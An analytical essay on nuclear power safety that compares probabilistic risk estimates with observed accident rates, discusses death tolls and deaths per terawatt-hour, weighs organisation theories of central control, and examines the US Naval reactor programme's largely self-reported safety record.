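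A fault tree supplies the probability for each branch by working backwards from a failure to its causes. A diesel generator might fail because its fuel pump breaks, its battery is flat or somebody left a valve closed. Any one of these is enough, so their probabilities roughly add up. Emergency power fails completely only if every generator fails, so there the engineers multiply. The result of the whole exercise is the core damage frequency:

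core damage frequency = sum over all initiating events of (frequency of the event × probability that the protections then fail).

*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) represents this idea as a series of random events, some of which occur when the protections cannot stop them.

Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, that each of its two generators fails to start once in 50 attempts, and that in one case out of ten the staff cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, the core damage frequency from this cause is

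0.05 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.000002,

or 2 in a million per year. Now suppose that one generator failure in 20 has a cause that also disables the other, such as contaminated fuel. The result rises to about 7 in a million. The engineers' assumption about common-cause failure, for which data are scarce, has more than tripled the answer.

Risk assessments of real plants are very large. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initiating events, including 66 internal fires, 26 classes of earthquake and a solar storm. It has 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. Most countries require operators to calculate the frequency of core damage and of large releases of radioactive material. Estimates of the harm to people after a release are much less common.

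Systematic use of PRA began with the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. In 1978, after a critical review, the NRC said it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable. PRA became more important after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because operators used it to find weak points in their own plants. German and American studies published in 1980 and 1990 gave core melt frequencies between 0.04 and 3.4 per 10,000 reactor-years.

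The NRC's goal is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Manufacturers claim much lower figures for new designs. Raju cites claims of about 1 in 1.4 million for the French EPR and 1 in 2 million for the American AP1000.

### Why the calculated rates are lower than the observed ones

A fleet that exactly met the NRC's goal would average about two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, so three would be unremarkable. At the 1975 study's rate, the average would be one, and the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, that chance would be only about 1 in 900. The record is therefore strong evidence that past reactors had a higher average accident rate than 1 in 100,000, but it is consistent with their having met the NRC's goal.

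*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the three to five core damage events observed with the roughly one expected at a rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as one event, that gap could easily be bad luck. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) shows a much larger gap. For 400 reactors, the rate based on past events, 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, implies one major accident every 25 years, while the PRA rate of 1 in a million implies one every 2,500 years.

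Raju tested the manufacturers' figures with Bayes' theorem, which updates a prior belief about the accident rate using the accidents that happened. He started by treating all rates as equally likely. Even with Fukushima counted as one accident, he put the probability that the AP1000 figure was right at 3 in 10 million trillion. When he allowed for safety improving exponentially with experience, the probability rose to only about 1 in a trillion.

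This result is less decisive than it looks because Raju assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the early days. The AP1000 claim requires a roughly thousandfold improvement over the historical average, so the assumption largely rules it out before any data are considered. The record of old reactors still shows that very low figures need more support than a manufacturer's calculation, though it cannot prove that a new design is no better. More support is especially important because earlier calculations contained the same kind of mistake. In 1966, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that three major subsystems would each fail only once in 100 years.

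One reason for the gap is that failures are less independent than the models assume. The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Risk models are also incomplete. About 30 percent of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences that the NRC's models did not contain. Many PRAs cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. Yet in the database that Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues compiled, about a quarter of the events relevant to core damage happened while the reactor was shut down or changing power. PRA specialists reply that the method is sound and that critics overlook its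 stated scope. That is a fair defence of the method, but a calculation that excludes external hazards such as tsunamis cannot support a promise about the total risk.

PRA describes one plant as it is now, while accident counts average over decades and hundreds of plants. Some of the gap therefore reflects real differences between plants rather than errors in the calculations. For example, the PRA for the Swiss Beznau plant gives a much lower frequency after its owners spent about half a billion dollars on protected backup systems.

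### Why a few accidents dominate the losses

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette listed 174 accidents and incidents from across the industry, including mines and fuel factories, in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). They estimated the cost of each in dollars, adding $6 million for each death. They expanded the list to 216 in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016).

Costly events had become less frequent. The rate fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then levelled off at around 0.003 per reactor per year for events costing at least $20 million. The typical event also became cheaper, with the median falling from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest losses grew. For events after 1980, the researchers fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds *x* million dollars, once it has passed $20 million, is

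(20 / *x*)^0.55.

A loss ten times as large is then only about 3.5 times as rare. Distributions like this have heavy tails, and the average loss depends almost entirely on the few largest events. In the larger dataset, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 percent of the damage. The researchers also found signs that the very largest events, which they call "dragon kings", exceed what the Pareto curve predicts, perhaps because failures amplify one another beyond a certain point.

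The formula gives an estimate of how often to expect an accident as costly as Fukushima. Fukushima's cost of $166 billion is 8,300 times the threshold, so about 0.7 percent of events should cost at least that much. With 388 reactors and 0.003 events per reactor per year, about 1.2 events are expected each year. The probability of one this costly is therefore about 0.8 percent a year, which reaches 50 percent over roughly 85 years. The 2016 paper's estimate for a 50 percent chance is 60 to 150 years, depending on the assumptions. The 2015 version's was 50 years, with "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

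Cost is an awkward measure of safety, as Wheatley and Sornette later argued with other colleagues. In 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The core survived, but the total cost was $32 billion to $54 billion, nearly all of it for safety improvements across the industry. In 2007 an earthquake closed the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan at a cost of at least $12.6 billion, but the event rated zero on the seven-level international scale of nuclear accidents. By contrast, a 1982 accident at another Chernobyl reactor rated five and cost at most $100 million. A strict regulator can make an incident more expensive by keeping a plant closed, so these costs are a poor test of whether regulation makes plants safer.

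The heavy tail also appears in the newer database, which has 870 civilian events and mostly official sources. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for about 80 percent of the total cost. A country could therefore have decades of falling incident rates and still lose more in one accident than in all the others combined.

### Whether plants have become safer

Rose and Sweeting tested whether accident rates fell as the industry gained experience. There were too few core melts to test this, so they included lesser events. In a list from the Guardian newspaper, 16 events at power plants met their criteria, and the rate stayed at about 1 per 1,000 reactor-years, with no detectable decline. In Sovacool's list of 99 events, the rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 per 1,000 in 2010. The industry's experience grew more than 150-fold over those years, so a 2.5-fold improvement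 seems modest.

Both lists have gaps. The International Atomic Energy Agency receives reports of significant events but keeps them public for only 12 months. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) calls for more openness. Sovacool's list has 54 events in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. American reactors may have had more accidents, or American journalists and regulators may have reported more of them. If reporting also improved over time, the counts could understate how much the industry learned from experience.

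Near misses offer more data. For each one, analysts use a PRA model to estimate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. They add these probabilities and divide the total by the number of reactor-years. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues applied this method to American plants and found that the core damage frequency had fallen about a hundredfold since Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and possibly as low as 1 in 100,000. They attribute the fall to new equipment and to learning under the NRC's reforms after the accident.

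This is the best statistical evidence here that regulation made reactors safer, but it is not conclusive. The method relies on the same models that missed 30 percent of near misses, and one of the researchers worked at the Leibstadt plant. Operators also had their own reasons to improve, since a plant that breaks down less often earns more. *Correlation between events with different safety significance in nuclear power plants* (2022) gives another reason for caution. It found that minor and serious events rise and fall together, but how closely varies between databases.

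The severe accidents are weak evidence in the same direction. According to Raju's running totals, the world's reactors had run for about 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 1986, with two severe accidents. There has been one in the roughly 16,000 reactor-years since. The later rate is one-eighth of the earlier one, but if the risk had never changed, there would still be about a 10 percent chance of two or more of the three accidents falling in the first fifth of the reactor-years.

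Long quiet periods are weak evidence for the same reason. At the average rate of 1.5 severe accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of none in the 15 years since Fukushima is about 37 percent. The chance of the 25 quiet years between Chernobyl and Fukushima was about one in five. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the world would need 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or nearly 700 years with today's fleet. The evidence for a single country is weaker still. India had only about 357 reactor-years of experience by the end of 2011, too few to support the claim by a former head of its Atomic Energy Commission that the chance of an accident there was "1-in-infinity". Even with no core melts, that record is compatible with a rate more than 50 times the world average.

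How much one accident changes an estimate also depends on the method. In the simple count, Fukushima raised the number of severe accidents from two to three, and the rate by half. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* uses a model that gives more weight to recent years, and the estimated risk for the following year rose tenfold.

None of these studies tests the effect of central control. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette suggested that future research compare state-run industries with competitive ones. The three large accidents, at a privately owned American plant, a Soviet state plant and a private Japanese utility's plant, are too few to connect ownership with risk.

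### How many people the accidents killed

No one has linked any deaths to radiation from Three Mile Island. Chernobyl killed two people at first, and 28 more died of radiation poisoning within three months. Several thousand people who were children or teenagers at the time later developed thyroid cancer, which is usually treatable. UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, counted 15 deaths from these cancers by 2005.

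Estimates of the final toll are much higher because they include future cancers among people who received small doses. If 500 million people each receive 0.5 mSv, the linear no-threshold model predicts about 25,000 cancers, too few to detect among the many millions that would occur anyway. The totals depend on the model and on how many people researchers include.

The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. *Estimates of the cancer burden in Europe from radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident* (Cardis et al., 2006) predicted about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065 (range 6,700 to 38,000). *The Other Report on Chernobyl* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006), which a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned, predicted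 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide.

Most of the deaths at Fukushima came from the response. Hospitals and nursing homes moved frail patients in a hurry, and many older people died after losing their homes and regular care. In 2016 Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette cited 573 deaths from the evacuation. The official count of disaster-related deaths in Fukushima prefecture has since passed 2,300, though some of these resulted from the earthquake and tsunami rather than the reactors. The Japanese government has accepted that radiation caused one worker's death from lung cancer. *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident* (Ten Hoeve and Jacobson, 2012) predicted 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

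A regulator that considers only radiation could therefore make an accident deadlier by ordering people to leave when staying would be safer. Death tolls also understate the damage. Deaths and ill-health make up less than a quarter of Chernobyl's estimated cost and less than a tenth of Fukushima's. The rest includes abandoned land, lost businesses and replacement electricity.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

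Other ways of making electricity also kill people, mostly through air pollution. *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Ritchie, 2020), published by Our World in Data, compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours). Its nuclear figure corresponds to a Chernobyl toll of only a few hundred deaths.

Rose and Sweeting's country figures add up to about 77,500 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity by the end of 2015. The three calculated nuclear rows below use this total to show the death rate under higher tolls. Each row assumes 2,300 deaths for Fukushima and a different toll for Chernobyl.

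| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear, 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.8 |
| Nuclear, 16,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.24 |
| Nuclear, 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.08 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear, Ritchie's figure | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Even using the highest estimate of Chernobyl's death toll, nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths per unit of energy than coal and fewer than gas. Whether it is as safe as wind and solar depends on which estimate is right. One more accident could also raise nuclear power's average death rate, since most nuclear plants have more people living around them than Fukushima did.

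Safety rules can therefore cause deaths if they keep nuclear plants from being built and fossil fuels take their place. A large reactor produces about 10 terawatt-hours a year. On Ritchie's figures, producing the same amount from coal would kill about 250 people a year, and from gas about 28. If severe accidents happen 1.5 times per 10,000 reactor-years and kill 6,000 people on average, they cause about one death a year per reactor. A rule that halved the accident risk would prevent about one death every two years, so a one-year delay that kept coal plants running could cause as many deaths as the rule would prevent over centuries.

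The comparison exaggerates the case against strict rules in some places. Modern coal plants with good filters kill fewer people than the average coal plant. High construction costs and cheap gas also stop companies from building reactors. Where wind or solar would replace the missing reactor, the delay causes few or no deaths. The calculation also leaves out the value of avoiding an evacuation, which could justify a rule that saves very few lives.

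## What organisation theory predicts about central control

Three large accidents are too few to show whether central control makes reactors safer. Organisation theorists, who study how large organisations make decisions and why they fail, have reasons to expect either result.

### The case for central control

A few bad plants can account for most of an industry's risk. Suppose nine plants each have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year and the tenth plant's is 1 in 1,000. The tenth plant contributes more than 90 percent of the group's risk, and bringing it up to the others' standard would cut the total about elevenfold. A body with authority over all ten can require that improvement, while separate owners can improve only their own plants.

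Central control could also help plants learn from each other's incidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes a warning that never reached the operators there. In September 1977 a relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started up to replace the water. Pressure was falling in the core but rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. The operators feared that the tank would fill up, so they cut back the pumps. They found the faulty valve before the core was damaged.

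An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, which had built the reactor, investigated and urged the company to warn every plant with the same equipment. An engineer at another utility had independently described the same danger in a report that reached the NRC that November. Neither warning reached Three Mile Island before operators there made the same mistake in March 1979. If one organisation had run both plants, the warning would have had to pass between fewer organisations.

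A large operator can also afford specialists in earthquakes, metal fatigue and reactor physics, who would hardly have enough work at a company with one reactor. It has no competitor that can cut prices by skimping on safety, and it can't shift the blame to another company after an accident. After Three Mile Island, Babcock and Wilcox blamed the plant's operators for not following correct procedures, although its own staff had known for over a year that operators might make that mistake.

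Some of these benefits don't require a single owner. A national regulator can impose one standard on many companies, though it may decide not to, as in 1973, when the US Atomic Energy Commission excused existing plants from adding a backup emergency shutdown system because of the cost. Companies can also pool their experience. When Perrow wrote, utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. According to NRC guidance, staff at Idaho National Laboratory have since searched such reports for failures with a shared cause and entered those failures in a national database.

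A lack of competitors does not remove the pressure to cut corners either. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe how NASA, a public agency, hurried Space Shuttle launches to justify its budget. The Shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in place that let it fly with unresolved problems.

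### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), developed the Three Mile Island case into a theory about two properties of technical systems. One is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. People in such a system have no time to improvise and must follow instructions worked out in advance, so Perrow concluded that tight coupling calls for central control.

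The other property is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the staff cannot readily see. Rule-writers have not foreseen the resulting faults, so the people nearest to a fault need the discretion to investigate and try things.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable interactions | Either works (most factories) | Central control (a dam) |
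| Unexpected interactions | Local discretion (a university) | Needs both (a nuclear plant) |

Reactors have both properties. Perrow argued that an organisation cannot train its staff to obey rules strictly and also expect them to depart from the rules when the rules are wrong. At Three Mile Island, the operators' training led them to protect the pressuriser, which was the wrong priority. But improvising was also dangerous, because cutting back the pumps could damage the core within minutes, and even the experts who came to the plant did not at first understand what was happening.

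In Perrow's view, adding safeguards does not solve the problem, because each one creates new interactions. Engineers had installed zirconium inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 a piece of it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but they think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Perrow later accepted some of this, and in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999) he recommended dividing systems into units with monitored links between them, even if that made them somewhat less efficient. A reactor that could stay cool for days without pumps would be less tightly coupled, and its staff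 would have time to think.

Normal accident theory fits only one of the three large nuclear accidents, Three Mile Island. Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies* (The Montreal Review) that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because he reserves the term for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe. He considered both preventable, so better management or regulation might have stopped them.

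Perrow's dilemma is about who gives the orders when a plant is in trouble. It has little bearing on who should own the plant, since a state that owns every reactor can still let the shift supervisor decide.

### The reply from the flight deck

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They argued that these organisations escape the dilemma by moving authority around. Their best-known example is the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier, which *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes from observations at sea.

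An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flights on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Officers do not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong. Up to a dozen people listen as crews set the arresting gear, the cables that stop each landing aircraft, and any of them can speak up about a wrong setting. On one carrier, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. The carrier kept this record even though almost the whole crew of a carrier changes every 40 months.

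Weick argued that the centre can control how people think instead of what they do. If everyone has the same training and assumptions, people on the spot will tend to act as the centre would have wanted. A nuclear company could apply this by training all its operators to one standard and letting any of them shut down a reactor.

Dulac and colleagues object that carriers are loosely coupled. The researchers were aboard in peacetime, when an aircraft can wait or land elsewhere. The sailor can also only stop a landing, not order one. Stopping offers less safety at a reactor, where decay heat must still be removed after shutdown. The reactor at Three Mile Island had already shut down when its operators cut back the pumps, and neither of their options looked clearly safe.

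Local decisions can also combine to cause accidents. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their choices affected one another. This is an argument for having somebody at the centre who can see the whole system.

The school's researchers observed commercial reactors as well as ships, according to a practitioner's essay, *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*. But *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same tradition, notes that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations, which may not have been typical of the whole. An excellent control room would therefore not prove that the nuclear ministry above it is reliable, just as an excellent flight deck does not prove that the navy is.

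Even if the school is right, its findings only partly support central control. Rochlin and colleagues found that no two carriers were quite alike and that captains ran them differently. They doubted that more standardisation would be wise, and they admired the combination of common training with a good deal of local freedom.

### Sagan's answer

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of false alarms and near-accidents, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better, even though the case should have favoured the high-reliability school. The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. Sagan put more weight than Perrow on self-interest. People who fear blame hide mistakes, and an organisation that wants to protect its reputation may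 learn the wrong lesson from them.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he gave three reasons why more guards might not make nuclear sites more secure. A shared weakness could defeat all the guards at once. Each guard might make less effort because the others are there. And managers might take more risks because they feel protected. Dulac and colleagues describe this last effect in the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. The decision rested partly on confidence that a second rubber seal would hold if the first failed, but both failed.

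Adding a second inspector can make faults more likely to be missed if both inspectors reduce their effort. If one careful inspector misses 10 percent of faults, two who work independently and with the same care miss only 1 percent. But if each relaxes and misses 35 percent, together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12 percent, which is worse than one careful inspector alone. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that this problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety task.

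Support for Sagan's hypotheses is mostly theoretical. A mathematical model in *Redundancy and Reliability* confirms that reduced effort can make a system with more backups less reliable. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a site, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Neither paper measures how real guards or inspectors behave.

In nuclear power, an operator and a regulator may each assume that the other has checked a weld, which is a reason to make one body clearly responsible. But merging them would leave nobody outside to notice the merged body's mistakes.

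### What evidence would decide between them

Severe accidents are too rare to settle the dispute. At the historical average rate, half of today's 440 reactors would have about three severe accidents in a century. If high-reliability habits halved that number, random variation could easily hide the difference.

Near misses are more common, but both sides can cite them as evidence. Sagan called this "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase that a Hudson Institute paper on nuclear forces repeats. A false alarm that officers catch in time may show that the safeguards work, or that they nearly failed. It helps to know what prevented the accident. At Davis-Besse, the operators had time to find the fault because the reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity. That was luck, but anyone simply counting avoided accidents would record it as a success.

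A fairer test would rate plants for high-reliability habits in advance and then follow their near misses for years. Researchers would record whether anyone had foreseen each sequence of failures, whether a planned safeguard or luck had stopped it, and whether other plants later repeated the mistake. If the high-reliability school is right, plants with these habits should depend less on luck and repeat fewer mistakes, whereas Perrow's theory implies that unforeseen combinations of failures should keep appearing even at the best plants.

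The evidence is mixed. The American near misses that were missing from the NRC's models largely fit Perrow's theory, but estimated core damage frequency has fallen far more since Three Mile Island than his theory would predict. Neither finding isolates the effect of central control. To measure that effect, researchers would need to follow the same plants before and after a single operator took them over, and compare them with plants that kept their owners.

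### The cost of uniformity

Uniform standards have a drawback of their own, because identical equipment can fail for identical reasons. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

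or about 1 in 20,000, which is roughly 50 times as often. A third identical safeguard would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. It would be better to make the two safeguards less alike, for example by buying them from different manufacturers. If that cut the share of common failures to 1 percent, both would fail together about once in 90,000 demands.

Maintenance can create the same weakness. A Lockheed airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off every newly installed oil plug. The NRC reports that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the time that safety systems in nuclear plants are out of action, although it warns that uncertainties in its models may lead it to overstate the danger. Analysts look for such failures in groups of components with the same manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

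A standardised fleet has these similarities across the whole country. Suppose each reactor design has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. With 50 reactors of 50 different designs, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one has a flaw, but almost no chance that many do. With 50 reactors of one design, there is a 99 percent chance that none has a flaw and a 1 percent chance that they all do. The expected number of flawed reactors is 0.5 in both cases. But if the single design turns out to be flawed, the regulator has to choose between closing the whole fleet and letting it run with a known fault.

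In return, operators of a uniform fleet learn faster. A flaw that appears once in 100 reactor-years would take about a century to appear at a one-off reactor but about two years among 50 identical ones, and engineers could then use the same repair at all of them. Standardisation therefore works well against faults that first appear as minor trouble, but badly when the first sign is a severe accident or when one event can trigger the fault at many plants together. France accepted this trade-off when it built its reactors in a few standard series.

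The people who write the rules can also be a common cause of failure. Rochlin and colleagues note that separate teams in separate compartments set an aircraft carrier's four arresting-gear engines, so the teams can all go wrong together only if the command they receive is wrong. Similarly, if a central body underestimates how high a flood could rise, every plant that relies on its figure will have a flood wall that is too low.

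### Why bad news stops rising

A central body can correct its mistakes only if it hears about them. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* describes an economic model in which a head office relies on reports from managers who each favour their own division. Plant managers have a similar bias. A fault may mean a shutdown, a missed target or an awkward question about who approved the equipment, so they are tempted to describe it as minor or wait for more evidence before reporting it.

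Small distortions add up along a chain of command. If a warning has to pass through five managers, and each has an 80 percent chance of passing it on, the chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With three separate chains of the same length, the chance that at least one delivers the warning is about 70 percent. Journalists, outside scientists and rival companies can provide other routes, as can an independent regulator if the industry has not captured it.

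A warning can get lost without anyone concealing it. At Babcock and Wilcox, the memo about Davis-Besse went to the customer service department, where a manager said he had given it to two subordinates, who did not remember seeing it. Months later, a colleague asked him about it at a water cooler. He replied that there was no problem and hurried off to a meeting, and the colleague was unsure which problem he meant. Perrow concluded that everyone had done their job and that the memo was simply a low priority.

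Obedience makes the problem worse. The carrier researchers described the navy as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that a ship was unready until the situation was already serious. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel while surfacing. APSF (2003), a foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, used the collision as a lesson for hospitals because two crew members had not questioned their commander's actions, even though their jobs required them to.

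Secrecy blocks other safeguards that might make up for a weak chain of command. Operators cannot learn from accidents at other plants if they never hear of them, as happened in the Soviet nuclear industry, and outside experts cannot challenge secret analyses. When the same ministry owns the plants, employs the inspectors and decides what to publish, an engineer whose superiors ignore a warning has nobody else to report it to.

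## What comparisons between operators show

In the US Navy's reactor programme, a single office designs the reactors, writes the safety rules, trains the crews and inspects the work. This kind of arrangement worries many organisation theorists, but the programme has never reported a reactor accident, which makes it the best case for central control.

The legal basis of the U.S. naval reactor program is Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed in 1982 and Congress later wrote into law. The order makes one director, who holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department, responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal. The NRC does not license these reactors. The director's term is eight years, so most directors serve under more than one president. This gives safety decisions some protection from short-term politics, and a civilian regulator loses that protection if a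 government directs it.

### The naval record

At the end of 2025 the U.S. Navy had 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and three moored training ships, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026). With two reactors in each carrier and one in each of the other vessels, that makes 96, almost the same as the 95 commercial reactors that the NRC licenses. The Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. Two nuclear submarines, Thresher and Scorpion, sank in the 1960s with a total of 228 people aboard, but the Navy does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

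Even 7,000 reactor-years are too few to prove that naval reactors are safer than average. At the historical world rate of 1.5 severe accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, that much operation would produce about one accident on average, with about a 35 percent chance of none. The Navy's record is compatible with a true rate nearly three times the world average.

Doses are a better basis for comparison because they accumulate every year. The collective dose is the sum of everyone's individual doses, in person-sieverts. The table uses Mueller and colleagues' figures for 1983, when the commercial total peaked, and for 2024.

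| | Navy ships and bases | Navy shipyards | Commercial plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average dose, 1983 (mSv) | 0.66 | 1.66 | 4.5 |
| Average dose, 2024 (mSv) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| Collective dose, 1983 (person-sieverts) | 18.3 | 35.1 | 565 |
| Collective dose, 2024 (person-sieverts) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 49 |
| Fall in collective dose | 95% | 95% | 91% |

The averages include everyone monitored, even people with no measurable dose. The Navy's doses were lower in both years, but the commercial total fell almost as steeply. Commercial plants achieved this with many owners and a separate regulator, so a large fall in doses did not require a single operator. The remaining difference has little effect on health. At one cancer per 10,000 mSv, a year's work at the 2024 level would eventually cause about five cancers among commercial workers and less than one in the Navy.

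Part of the Navy's improvement came from a change in measurement. Between 2008 and 2010, its ships and bases adopted new dosemeters, and staff subtract natural background radiation from the readings. The collective dose at those ships and bases fell from 6.7 to 2.1 person-sieverts in those two years.

Central authority had a clearer effect in the 1960s. Doses exceeded 50 mSv for 513 shipyard workers in 1966. The programme made 50 mSv the annual limit from 1967, and only one shipyard worker exceeded it that year. Commercial plants did not have to apply the same limit until 1994. The shipyards' collective dose fell more slowly, from 188 person-sieverts in 1966 to 131 in 1970 and 53 in 1975. A central order could eliminate the highest doses almost at once, but reducing the collective dose also took better working methods. Engineers reduced the radioactive corrosion products in the pipes, and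 crews rehearsed difficult jobs on mock-ups and put up temporary shielding.

Training is also strict and uniform. Sailors who operate reactors spend six months at Nuclear Power School and another six on a training reactor. Officers must pass written and oral examinations at headquarters before heading a ship's engineering department, and take a three-month course there before commanding a nuclear ship. The technicians who oversee radiation work train for 6 to 12 months and requalify at least every two and a half years, with surprise drills in between.

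Workers must follow written procedures word for word, but a technician who sees a radiological mistake developing must stop the job, whoever is doing it. The programme therefore combines central rules with local authority to stop work, much as aircraft carriers do on their flight decks, but it gives technicians less freedom to improvise than flight-deck crews have.

### How much of the record is self-reported

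Nearly all of the evidence comes from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. Mueller and his two co-authors work for the programme, and its director approved their report. The programme's *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026) is also the source of the claim that no member of the public has received measurable exposure from its operations.

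The programme does have internal checks. Each shipyard has a resident representative who reports to the director rather than to the shipyard's managers, and headquarters staff carry out further inspections. These checks help when a shipyard makes a mistake but are less useful when the director makes one.

Outside agencies have checked the dose records. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined Portsmouth Naval Shipyard and concluded in 1983 that its dose data were complete and its radiation controls adequate. In 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, finished a 14-month review of the programme's Energy Department sites. It found that the laboratories measured exposure accurately and that reported doses were lower overall than at commercial plants. These reviews make large-scale falsification unlikely, but they are more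 than 30 years old, and the findings that Mueller and colleagues quote from them mostly concern doses, not the chance of a reactor accident.

Incident counts can't be used to measure the programme's progress over the years, because it lowered its threshold for what counted as an incident as performance improved. It did this to keep staff reporting small mistakes, which is good safety practice.

The programme also assesses claims against itself. By its count, people have filed 1,902 claims for radiation injury and won 73, and the Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. Since 2023 the programme has left new claims by veterans out of this total because it objects to how the Department of Veterans Affairs decides them. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 claims and won 128.

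The Navy may well be right about most of these cases. In 89 percent of the 2025 claims, the lifetime dose was under 10 mSv, and a dose of 10 mSv would raise the rate of solid cancer death by only about 0.5 percent, according to the international study of nuclear workers. But leaving the claims out makes the official total look much smaller, and an independent body would have less reason to exclude them.

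### Small reactors, discipline and money

Naval reactors are easier to keep safe in some ways. Their exact power is secret, but public estimates put a typical submarine reactor at a few hundred megawatts of heat or less, compared with about 3,000 for a large power reactor. Just after shutdown, a 200-megawatt reactor produces about one-fifteenth as much decay heat as a 3,000-megawatt one. A submarine reactor also contains less radioactive material and is surrounded by seawater that can carry heat away.

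Reactor size could also explain much of the difference in doses. In 2024, the commercial industry's collective dose was about 18 times the Navy's, from a similar number of reactors. But if each commercial reactor produces ten or more times as much heat, the doses per unit of energy would be much closer.

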